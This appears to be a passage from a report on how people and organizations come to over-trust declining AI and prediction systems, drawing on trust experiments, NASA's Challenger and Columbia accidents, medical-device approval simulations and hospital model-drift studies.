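It is less clear whether "complacency" is the right word. As in Lijo's model of checking time, someone with several tasks may sensibly look less often at equipment that seldom fails, and will then miss some failures. The number of missed failures therefore does not show whether people were careless or made a reasonable choice. To show carelessness, a researcher would need to work out how often people should have looked, given the time checking takes and the harm missed failures cause, and show that they looked less often.

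### When trust falls quickly

Other experiments found the opposite problem, in which a few errors did lasting damage to people's trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) ran a betting game with 297 people. Each participant saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether it was correct. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

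In the normal version, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was a useful guide to when it was right. For one group, the researchers inserted five wrong answers with high confidence after the tenth question, then returned to normal. This group bet 5 cents on average, while the control group, which never saw those five answers, bet 7 cents. After question 40, when participants had seen at least 25 normal answers in a row, the first group's judgments were right 90% of the time, close to the control group's 92%. They had relearned how to read the AI but were still reluctant to act on it, betting 5.3 cents against the control group's 6.8.

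More errors did not lower the bets much further, but they did reduce winnings. People who saw nine confident errors won 118 cents over the remaining questions, compared with 158 after five and 207 after none. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, people also bet less on the other kind of question.

Participants in this game were already used to an AI that was wrong three times in ten. The harm came from its confidence no longer indicating when it was likely to be wrong. An equal number of correct answers given with low confidence did less harm. The bets also reflect people's confidence in their own reading of the AI, including when they bet that it was wrong, so they measure trust only roughly.

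Studies of automation have had similar results. For *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), Yang, Schemanske and Searle gave 75 people a memory test with an automatic aid and asked them to rate their trust in the aid after each of 40 trials. A failure by the aid lowered trust more than a success raised it, and the loss was larger when the participant's final answer was also wrong. They describe a similar pattern in a 1992 experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant for 60 trials. Trust rose slowly while a pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed on trials 26 and 40.

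Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, often more readily than one would abandon a person who made the same mistake. Peters and Scharlau note that this predicts less reliance after the run of bad advice in their experiment, which they did not find. They suggest that occasional errors in the early blocks may have weakened participants' reaction to the bad run. None of these experiments includes a human adviser who makes the same errors, so they can show that errors damage trust but not that people judge machines more harshly.

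Users can react strongly to single errors and still miss a slow decline. Suppose each correct output raises a user's trust by one point and each wrong one lowers it by nine. On average, trust then rises if the system is right more than 90% of the time and falls if it is right less often. If reliability drops from 98% to 92%, the error rate quadruples, but trust keeps rising, only more slowly.

This rule ignores the fact that trust levels off with repeated use, but some evidence does suggest such a threshold. Rittenberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people used an aid that was perfectly reliable for 30 trials and then 90%, 80% and 70% reliable, in random order. Trust declined steadily only at 70%.

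### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change in the adviser | Did participants learn whether it was right? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rittenberg and colleagues | 100% to 50%, in steps of ten points | No | Trust fell after a delay |
| Holland and colleagues | 100% to 50%, in steps of ten points | No | Trust stayed flat, and people switched to the aid's answer slightly less |
| Peters and Scharlau | 90% to 75%, 60% and 45%, then back to 90% | Only in practice | No clear change in ratings after the first drop, and performance recovered |
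| Liu, using the chess data | 80% to 20% at once | Yes | Performance collapsed, then partly recovered |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Five confident errors in a row | Yes | Bets fell and stayed low |

All the gradual declines in the table happened without feedback, while the abrupt changes happened with it. People may therefore have reacted more clearly to the abrupt changes because they were faster or because people saw the errors. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary only the feedback or only the speed of the decline.

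Feedback probably explains much of the difference. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the right answer after every question adjusted their reliance within a few rounds. People can also learn an odd pattern if it is consistent. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) got better at interpreting an AI's confidence scores with practice, even when the researchers had inverted the scores.

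Without feedback, people have to judge an adviser mostly by how often it contradicts them, and how much that tells them depends on their own skill. Take a task with two possible answers. Let s be the chance that the user would be right alone and R the adviser's reliability, and assume that their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so the rate of disagreement is

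D = s(1 − R) + R(1 − s).

When R falls by a given amount, D rises by only 2s − 1 times that amount. A user who is right 95% of the time sees nine-tenths of the decline as extra disagreement, one who is right 60% of the time sees a fifth of it, and one who is guessing sees none. If the aid in the colour task went from perfect to useless, it would disagree with the 60% user on 25 of 50 pictures instead of 20.

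The same reasoning may explain why Peters and Scharlau found so little response to the first drop. Their participants rejected 55% of wrong advice and 14% of correct advice. If those rates held throughout, a participant would have disagreed with the AI on 4.4 of the 24 pictures in a block when the AI was 90% reliable, and on 5.9 when it was 75% reliable. The AI's errors rose from 2.4 to 6 per block, but the participant would have noticed only one or two more disagreements.

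Rittenberg and colleagues found that participants' trust followed the aid's reliability more closely when they were more confident in their own ability. People who feel able to judge the pictures may at least try to judge the aid, even if they overestimate their skill.

Skilled people may reject good advice as well as bad. Liu also reanalysed two experiments in which an AI gave wrong advice on 5 of 24 cases. In one, non-experts judged art, and in the other, people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions. When the AI was wrong, the dermatology group kept 85% of their correct initial judgments, compared with 67% in the art group. When the AI was right and the participants were initially wrong, the dermatology group accepted its correction only 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art group. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference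 to expertise. Still, a department of experienced staff might resist a declining system's errors well but have gained little from the system before it declined.

Workload can cancel the advantage of skill. The participants in the complacency experiment could detect failures well when they had no other task. An expert who could spot most of an AI's errors will spot few if a long queue leaves no time to judge each case independently.

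### What laboratory sessions leave out

The betting game took an average of 6.7 minutes, and the whole decline in Peters and Scharlau's experiment covered 72 pictures. An employee might meet the same number of errors over several months, with holidays and other work in between, and would have to remember how well the AI used to perform. The sudden drop in trust after a bad run might also fade over a weekend. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks, during which their passive agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. This suggests that people can become less questioning over weeks, which a single session cannot show, though the study did not test an adviser that got worse.

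Laboratory declines are also very large. Researchers lowered reliability by 45 to 60 points to get a measurable response, while the decline in the earlier insurer example was ten points. The closest comparison is the first drop in Peters and Scharlau's experiment, which was 15 points and produced no clear change in trust.

The stakes in these experiments were small, usually a bonus of a few dollars or a prize for the best performers. People might watch more closely when an error could harm a patient or get them fired. But real jobs also come with deadlines and managers who expect the system to save time, which might make people watch less closely.

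Every participant also worked alone. An organization could notice a decline sooner by pooling what its staff see, since ten people who each see one extra error a week together have good evidence of it. It could also do worse than a lone participant if each person assumes someone else is keeping count.

Participants in the colour, image and betting tasks could not look up the right answer before deciding, so these experiments offer little evidence about how checking advice less often can hide a decline in its quality.

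## Organizational histories and the normalization of deviance

Unlike the participants in these experiments, an organization judges an AI system through reviews, written limits and approvals. When someone approves a slightly worse result, the approval stays on record, and the next reviewer can treat that result as normal. The organization can therefore accept more and more errors even if nobody comes to trust the system more.

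The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalization of deviance in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The case long predates today's AI systems, but it is an unusually well-documented example of an organization accepting worse and worse results.

### The Challenger O-rings

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. After a very cold night, the rubber-like O-rings sealing a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters failed, and hot gas burned through the booster wall. The boosters' design allowed for no joint failures, yet engineers had found O-ring damage on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an overview of how organizations slide towards accidents.

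In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) retraces how NASA kept flying the shuttle despite O-ring damage. After a mission, engineers would find damage and identify it as a sign of danger. NASA would officially acknowledge the danger, engineers would analyse the evidence, and the agency would formally class the damage as an acceptable risk and fly again. The first decision to accept damage set a numerical limit on it, and the successful flight that followed made the decision a precedent. When more damage appeared, engineers judged it against what NASA had already accepted. Each step could look reasonable even as the accepted damage moved further from the original design.

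At the time, the damage did not look like a steady trend. Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* describes how engineers would make a fix after a damaged flight, and then a flight with little or no damage would suggest that the fix had worked. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that one fix was a heat-resistant putty used as an extra sealant. Some damage had such unusual causes that engineers thought it unlikely to recur. Later, damage became so common that they took it as a sign the boosters were working as predicted.

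Every safe return strengthened the belief that the boosters were safe, but 24 safe flights are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. If each launch had a one-in-25 chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of 24 launches in a row without a loss would still be about 38%.

NASA's review process was meant to catch such mistakes. Before each launch, engineers defended their risk assessments at four levels of review. At the lowest level, they argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the charts had shrunk to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes, and the contradictory evidence was gone. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, but the way information moved through the organization hid how serious it was. A committee that receives one accuracy figure a quarter for its AI system has a similar problem.

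### Gamble or mistake

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters objected to launching in the cold, but NASA's managers went ahead. The report of the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident portrayed managers who knew the launch was risky and broke internal rules to keep to the schedule. One commissioner, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the earlier flights to Russian roulette.

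Vaughan started with much the same view and chose Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct, but she changed her mind after more than a year of research. Her sources eventually included over 122,000 pages of NASA documents, transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and her own interviews with key participants.

She found that several supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. In 1985, for example, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after severe damage, then waived it before every remaining flight that year. The Commission thought they were ignoring the constraint, but at NASA a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document allowing an exception after that review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, also appeared in assessments of other shuttle parts. NASA's procedures required engineers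 to decide whether the risks that remained after all precautions were acceptable.

Paperwork that follows the rules is weak evidence of good faith, since managers who were knowingly gambling could have filled in the same forms. Vaughan's stronger evidence is that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the assessments that justified earlier flights. NASA also often delayed launches. It had postponed Challenger three times, and the same booster engineers had once initiated a two-month delay. The Commission heard a selective account of the final night's discussion, because it called only the seven engineers who had opposed the launch, out of the 15 working engineers who took part.

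Vaughan accepts that schedules and budgets mattered, but argues that managers and engineers had learned to see compromises between cost, schedule and safety as normal. One booster manager told her he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on O-ring erosion, because losing a booster at sea was expensive and the erosion had no serious economic consequences. An insurer might similarly neglect wrongly paid claims because nobody complains about them.

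Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who objected most strongly to the launch, disliked her explanation and told her after reading a draft, "You make us sound like puppets." His conduct partly supports him, since he recognized the danger that night and said so. Normalization better explains why the earlier damage seemed acceptable than why the managers overruled a direct warning.

### A second shuttle

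After the Challenger accident, NASA transferred some of the managers responsible, and others retired early. The agency also began recording every anomaly to spot trends, admitted engineers to all levels of the pre-launch review, and created a new safety office. Seventeen years after Challenger, it lost the shuttle Columbia following a very similar series of decisions, which suggests that the first accident was not the work of a few reckless managers.

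Before the Columbia accident in 2003, foam had broken off the external fuel tank and struck the shuttle on other flights, although the design did not permit this. Those shuttles returned safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. On Columbia's last flight, foam damaged its heat protection during launch, and the shuttle burned up on re-entry. A few days later, the programme manager held up a similar piece of foam and said it was unlikely to be the cause, explaining, "We were comfortable with it."

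The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational causes of the Challenger accident. The new safety office lacked the direct authority that the Presidential Commission had called for, and local safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Budget decisions by the White House and Congress had undone some of the other improvements.

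The Board's conclusion does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because the Board compared its findings with her account of Challenger, and she worked for it as a researcher and wrote a chapter of its report. NASA's long acceptance of foam damage is documented, but investigators who had not read her book might have explained it differently.

### How a moving standard hides a decline

Suppose the insurer from the earlier example reviews its claim-sorting system every quarter and investigates only if accuracy has fallen by more than one point since the previous review. Accuracy is 95% at launch and falls by 0.8 points a quarter. It is 94.2% at the first review and 93.4% at the second, and the insurer approves the system both times. After ten quarters, accuracy is 87%, and no review has triggered an investigation.

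Under this rule, accuracy can keep falling indefinitely if each quarter's decline stays within the allowance. If the insurer had measured the one-point allowance from the system's launch accuracy of 95%, the second review would have triggered an alert, because accuracy had already fallen 1.6 points. At 3,000 claims a quarter, the system would have misrouted 72 more claims by the second review, and 1,320 more by the tenth, than if it had kept its launch accuracy.

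Real reviews use samples, so chance also affects the results. If the insurer rechecks 400 claims each quarter, it has to ignore apparent falls of up to about 2.5 points between reviews to keep false alarms to about one in 20. The fifth review then has only about a one-in-five chance of raising an alert. If the insurer instead compares each sample with its launch accuracy, known from a large test, that chance rises to more than nine in ten at the same false-alarm rate. With a moving standard, an unlucky low figure that nobody acts on also becomes the new reference, so an ordinary result next quarter looks like a recovery.

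Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a similar problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep. Each trial shows that a new drug is not much worse than the previous one, but over many trials the approved drugs become less effective. In the simulation, a manufacturer kept proposing updates to diagnostic software. An update could pass if tests showed that it improved either sensitivity or specificity and lowered the other by less than five points. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software correctly clears.

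Each proposed update made either sensitivity or specificity 2.5 percentage points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating between the two. When updates had to pass only against the latest approved version, average sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% over 200 rounds, and average specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9%. When updates had to pass against the original version, both stayed at about 78%.

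A launch standard can become too low, however, if the system improves after launch. In another simulation, the proposed updates first got better, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The software started at about 70% on both measures. When updates were compared only with the original version, the software lost some of its later gains and finished at about 75%. It finished at 80% when each update had to pass against every version approved so far, and also when updates were compared only with the latest version. A moving standard is therefore not always harmful, though it was in the first simulation, where each decline came with a small improvement that helped the update pass.

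Refusing all updates left the software at 70%, ten points lower than it would have been with more trust in new versions. Comparing each update with every approved version delays good updates, because the tests are stricter. When every proposed update was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole run under this rule and 77.1% when updates had to pass only against the latest version.

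American law fixes the reference in one comparable situation. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, can authorize in advance a manufacturer's plan for changing an AI device. If another company then seeks clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to the first, it must compare its device with the version cleared before any of the planned changes. A changed version can become the reference only after it has been cleared separately. This rule prevents new devices from inheriting an unnoticed decline, but it does not detect a decline in a device already in use.

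### Experiments on gradual change and near misses

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, tested whether people accept a gradual change that they would reject if it came all at once. In four laboratory studies, participants had to catch other people cheating, for example by approving or rejecting estimates of the money in a jar of coins. They objected less often when the cheating grew gradually than when it appeared abruptly, partly because they failed to notice the gradual change.

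That result resembles what happens in the insurer's quarterly reviews, but the experiments were about dishonesty, and people may judge a cheat differently from a piece of software. Harvard University revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The finding did not concern the 2009 paper, but it is a reason to look for independent replications before relying on the result.

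In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, events that would have ended badly but for luck. Participants judged a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster by luck much more like a successful manager than a failed one. In another task, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to choose a risky option. This matches how NASA treated damaged O-rings on shuttles that returned safely.

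A near miss provides some evidence of safety, but how much depends on why the worst outcome did not occur. Suppose the insurer's system approves a fraudulent claim and an adjuster spots it before payment. If the adjuster found it while rechecking every large claim, the insurer's safeguards worked, but if the adjuster opened the file only because the customer had an unusual name, the insurer was lucky. Neither case would appear in a monthly report that lists only losses, so both would look like successes.

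Research on real organizations suggests that they learn less from success than from failure. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied orbital launch organizations and found that they improved more from their failures than from their successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The data are historical, and a failed launch also brings investigations and new money, so experience of failure may not account for all of the improvement.

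A rocket failure is also impossible to miss. If organizations learn mainly from such conspicuous events, they will learn little from a gradual decline.

### The argument about AI

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an essay applying Vaughan's concept to AI. He argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable and let it trigger important actions, although the models do not consistently follow instructions, especially when an attacker is trying to manipulate them. When nothing goes wrong, companies relax or drop human oversight and mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security.

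In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recommended the essay and said it addressed a worry he had long had. He asked whether anyone would care about the problem before an attack caused serious economic harm. In a 2026 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, he discussed why unsolved security weaknesses would probably lead to an AI equivalent of the Challenger disaster.

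A record of safe operation is even weaker evidence for an AI system than it was for the shuttle, because attackers choose when to strike and may wait until the system controls something valuable. If nobody has tried to attack a system, a thousand uneventful days provide almost no evidence about whether it could resist an attack.

Rehberger's argument is mainly about oversight weakening around a system that was never reliable enough, so it does not require the system to get worse. Willison later described something closer to justified trust growing. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), he writes that as AI coding agents have become more reliable, he has stopped reviewing every line they write, even for software that other people will use. He sees an element of normalization of deviance in this, because every unreviewed success makes him more likely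 to trust an agent at the wrong moment.

Willison compares the agents to another team in a large company, whose code he would also use without reading it all. But an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to protect and cannot be held to account. Suppliers can also replace a model without renaming the product, so his good experience may be with a model he no longer uses.

Reading less code may still be the right decision if the agents now make far fewer mistakes, as in Lijo's model of checking time. Willison does not give an error rate, so his account does not show whether he trusts the agents too much. Rehberger and Willison are experienced observers, but neither measures how quickly companies reduce oversight or how often this leads to harm.

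### Limits of the comparison

Engineers could inspect the shuttle's boosters after a flight, and they measured, discussed and formally accepted the damage. By contrast, an insurer that rechecks 20 claims a month may never learn that its AI system has declined, and its staff can't normalize a decline they don't know about. Setting a fixed performance standard when the system is launched would not help until the insurer checked enough claims to tell whether the system still met it.

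Normalization in Vaughan's sense begins when the insurer sees the decline and adjusts its limits to accommodate it. For example, a monitoring system might send an alert whenever accuracy falls below 94%. After several alerts and no serious complaints, a manager lowers the limit to 93%, and some months later to 92%. More checking would not help, since the insurer already knows that accuracy has fallen. Someone needs to compare 92% with the original 95% and decide whether the total decline is acceptable.

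Normalization of deviance also requires a standard to deviate from. NASA's engineers had a design that permitted no joint failures. An organization that buys an AI assistant without deciding how many errors it can tolerate has no such standard, so any level of performance can come to seem normal.

In one respect, AI systems are easier to judge than the shuttle was. NASA had only 24 flights to learn from before the Challenger accident, and the failure it feared was rare. A claim-sorting system makes thousands of decisions, and checking a modest random sample of them can reveal an eight-point fall in performance long before any disaster. Rare but very serious errors are the exception, and for those a long record without an incident is as misleading as it was for NASA.

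*Rasmussen and practical drift* describes a model by safety researcher Jens Rasmussen in which the need to save money and effort gradually pushes work towards the limits of safe performance. Each step is small, and people rarely know exactly where the limit is until an accident happens. Much the same pressures affect how organizations check an AI system's work. Rechecking fewer claims saves money immediately, while the harm from missed errors comes later and often falls on someone else.

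Critics object that investigators find normalization of deviance only because they already know about the accident. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker points out that departures from procedure may be just as common before good outcomes. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, argues that such departures are usually a "drift to success", in which people gradually learn how to handle uncertainty.

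Vaughan's own evidence gives this objection some support. NASA accepted known flaws throughout the shuttle, and over 700 parts shared the boosters' official category, which covered parts whose failure could be catastrophic. Most of those parts never destroyed a shuttle, so no one could have picked out the O-rings in advance just by knowing that NASA had formally accepted their flaw. Willison made his forecast before any such disaster, so it does not rely on hindsight, but it is hard to prove wrong because it gives no date or defined outcome.

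An organization can detect normalization of deviance before an accident if it keeps a record of its original standard and every exception. Suppose the insurer lowers its accuracy target from 95% to 92% because it now handles harder claims. Its managers revised the standard deliberately if they considered the full three-point change, tested the system on both old and new kinds of claim, and estimated the cost of the extra errors. But if they approved the change one point at a time, at three separate meetings, and considered only the latest point at each, the minutes would show normalization of deviance even if no serious error had occurred.

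## Field records of predictive models in hospitals and business

A hospital may run the same prediction model for years, while a laboratory experiment on trust usually ends within an hour or so. Hospitals also keep records of what happened to their patients, so researchers can measure when a model got worse and by how much. The records contain much less about what doctors and managers thought of the model.

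### Missed warnings in cancer care

Since January 2019, a large academic cancer centre has used a model, Conversation Connect, to estimate each outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the estimate is at least 10%, the clinician gets a prompt to consider discussing what care the patient would want near the end of life. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020.

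Before the pandemic, the model failed to flag 41.0% of the cases in which the patient died within 180 days. From June to December 2020, it missed 57.5%. Patients' ages, other illnesses and overall mortality stayed about the same, but the share of appointments the model flagged fell from 34.7% to 28.2%.

The likely cause was missing data. The model uses 159 items from the previous six months of a patient's records. During the pandemic, more patients had appointments by phone or video and fewer had laboratory tests. The share of appointments with no recent test results rose from 17.7% to 24.1%. In late 2020, the average predicted risk was 1.5% for patients without results and 14.0% for those with them. Some patients without tests were probably healthier, but others may have had low scores only because they had not been tested.

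The decline lasted at least seven months, until the study ended. According to the published version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), the model's calibration and its overall ability to rank patients by risk did not worsen markedly. A hospital that tracked only those two measures could have missed the decline.

Clinicians would also have had trouble noticing the decline. A clinician with 50 appointments a week would have received about 14 prompts instead of 17, with no indication of which patients' prompts were missing.

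### Too many warnings about sepsis

The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by a company that makes hospital record systems, alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts after nurses reported getting too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

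The share rose partly because the hospitals had fewer patients. If the number of alerts had stayed at 953, the share would still have risen to 14%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts can disrupt a short-staffed hospital. The usual response to a sepsis alert was also designed for bacterial infections.

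The nurses' complaints were therefore good evidence that their workload had grown, but only weak evidence that the model had become less reliable. Still, Michigan reacted within weeks, whereas researchers measured the cancer model's decline only in retrospect, from its records. False alarms interrupt staff, but nobody has an obvious reason to complain about a missing alert or a claim the insurer wrongly paid.

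The sepsis model may have been unreliable from the start. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that it did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. Some of its apparent skill may have come from doctors' own suspicions, since the tests they order appear in the patient's record. A hospital that bought it as an early warning system could have been overconfident in it even if its performance never declined.

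Many hospitals let staff temporarily mute alerts to cope with false alarms, which can also make a model less useful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* estimates that muting lowered the AUC of the second version of the Epic model to 0.53 at one regional health system. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Patients who develop sepsis have often triggered a false alarm earlier in their stay, and muting that alarm can suppress a later one that would have helped.

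Muting may be the only practical way to handle so many alerts, but it can remove some of the most valuable ones and give staff another reason to distrust the model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, an eight-hour mute would have greatly reduced the number of alerts, but only a small share of the remaining alerts would have been correct.

### More false alarms among veterans

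The US Veterans Health Administration calculates a weekly risk score for more than 5 million veterans. One version estimates the chance that a veteran will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. The agency trained it on data from 2016 and started using it in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with hospitalizations and deaths by the following March.

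They focused on the 10% of veterans with the highest scores. Of those flagged in 2016, 18.3% went to hospital or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those flagged in 2020. This share is the model's precision, and its fall corresponds to about 18,000 false alarms on top of roughly 450,000.

The score's overall accuracy, which counts veterans it correctly left unflagged, was 89.87% in both 2016 and 2020. Most veterans are at low risk, so correct answers about them outweigh the errors among those flagged, and a manager who watched only overall accuracy would have seen no decline.

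Precision fell mostly because a smaller share of veterans went to hospital or died (2.97%, down from 3.76%), while the score still flagged the top 10%. It caught about 48% of these cases in both years, so the drop in cases would by itself lower precision from 18.2% to 14.4%. The score therefore ranked veterans about as well as before, but the veterans it ranked highly were at lower risk.

Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between 2016 and 2018 and associate the decline mainly with the pandemic. However, about two-thirds of the decline had already appeared in the scores from December 2019. The outcomes for those scores ran only to March 2020, when COVID-19 was just beginning to affect American hospitals, so the pandemic may not be the only cause.

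Meanwhile, the agency used the scores to track how many high-risk veterans received palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. Ravi Parikh, who worked on both this study and the cancer study, told HMP Global Learning Network that the share of false alarms among high-risk veterans receiving that care had risen from 61% to 69%. He added that palliative care can also help patients who are not close to death, so these visits were not necessarily wasted. The study appeared in August 2025, more than four years after the last outcomes it covers.

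### Monitoring inputs at Mayo Clinic and in Toronto

In 2018, Mayo Clinic introduced Control Tower, a model that predicts which hospital patients need palliative care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monitoring it. Four data scientists took monthly turns checking the system for five to ten minutes every Monday and Thursday. They compared the model's scores and 126 inputs from the latest two weeks with its training data.

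The Mayo team saw a gradual fall in recorded tests for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage. Doctors were still ordering the test, but under a new laboratory code that was not in the training data. The team linked the new code to the old input and logged the problem as fixed in July 2021. As in the cancer model, test results were missing from the model's inputs, but the Mayo team was watching for this while the model was in use.

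Most of the other problems in the team's log were technical failures, such as a late database update or an unannounced server restart. The IT department normally fixed these the same day, but repairs took up to a week during pandemic staff cuts.

The team also sent clinicians colour-coded messages about the model. Yellow meant they should use it with caution, for example because the scores were a day old, and red meant they should not use it until the team had fixed it. Such messages could help users adjust their trust to the model's current condition, but Faust and colleagues do not report whether clinicians followed them.

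They also could not tell how accurate the model was, because they had no data feed showing which patients received palliative care. They had planned to build one, but other work took priority. The scores stayed fairly stable, with the average probability rising by a reported 0.005% a day, which they consider too small to matter. If they mean percentage points, this adds up to about 3.7 points over two years, which could be a lot for a model whose scores are mostly near zero.

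In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a more automatic way to monitor inputs, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They built a model to predict death within two weeks and simulated its use on past data. Their detector picked up changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After those changes, the model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases was 0.12 lower. When two hospitals upgraded their troponin test, the detector found no shift.

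Subasri and colleagues report that updating the model after each detected shift raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. That gain is hard to believe because an AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, yet their model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the main groups of diseases they list. The study is better evidence that a change can be detected from a model's inputs than of how much updating helps. It offers no evidence about clinicians' trust because the deployment was simulated.

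### Models that stayed reliable

Some models kept working well through the same period. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) covers six models that predicted delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. The researchers tested them on records from after the training period, including the pandemic, and found no significant change in AUC and no surge in alerts. At one hospital, the AUC for kidney injury was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021.

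Predicted risks of delirium and sepsis drifted away from the actual rates, but this did not measurably reduce the models' value for decisions. Some of the researchers worked for the health software company Dedalus, and the team was testing its own models. Sepsis affected only about 2% of patients at each hospital, so the study could have missed a small decline.

Another hospital tracked a tool that helps doctors decide when to order blood cultures, which test for infection in the blood. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports that the tool's average AUC from October 2021 to September 2022 was 0.78, within the range of its original tests, although its training data included no COVID-19 patients. Dropping the tool just because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients would have meant losing one that still worked well.

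A stable AUC can hide a problem because it measures only how well a model ranks patients. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven kidney-injury models in which ranking stayed stable while the predicted probabilities became less accurate. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model estimated how many emergency patients would need a hospital bed. Its AUC was 0.860 on the training data and averaged 0.875 over six simulated years of later use, but its average daily error rose from 0.04 beds to 7.42. The training error is optimistic because developers fit the model to those data, but an error of seven beds would still matter far more to a bed manager than the AUC.

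### Late outcomes and prevented outcomes

Hospitals often can't check a prediction until long after someone has acted on it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists the scarcity of confirmed outcomes as a main obstacle to monitoring. The cancer model predicted death within 180 days, so even a centre that checked every outcome promptly could not have finished scoring its June 2020 predictions until about December.

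A second difficulty is that treatment prompted by a prediction can change the outcome (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*). Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of those cases, only 30 patients deteriorate, and the model's precision appears to be 30% when it was actually 60%.

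If p is the true precision and e is the share of cases that treatment prevents, the apparent precision is

p × (1 − e).

In the example, this is 60% × (1 − 0.5) = 30%. Apparent precision depends partly on how doctors respond to the model, so it can move in the opposite direction from true precision. Suppose the model gets worse, so that only 45 of 100 flagged patients would deteriorate, and doctors have grown tired of false alarms and stopped acting on its warnings. All 45 patients now deteriorate, and apparent precision rises from 30% to 45% although true precision has fallen from 60% to 45%.

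The reverse can happen when care improves. If doctors learn to prevent 48 of the original 60 cases, only 12 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorate. The model then appears right 12% of the time, and the hospital might drop it when it is helping the most patients.

Treatment also lowers the share of cases the model seems to catch. If another 15 patients deteriorate without being flagged, the model identified 60 of 75 cases, or 80%, but the hospital's records show 30 of 45, or 67%. If developers retrain the model on those records without accounting for treatment, it will underestimate the risk for patients like those it flagged.

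A hospital can avoid this distortion by running the model for a while before launch without showing staff its predictions. That gives an undistorted starting figure but can't reveal a later decline. To measure a decline, the hospital could withhold a random share of warnings, but if the warnings work, some patients would be harmed. Recording which flagged patients received treatment helps. However, doctors usually treat the patients who seem sickest, so a simple comparison with untreated patients would be misleading.

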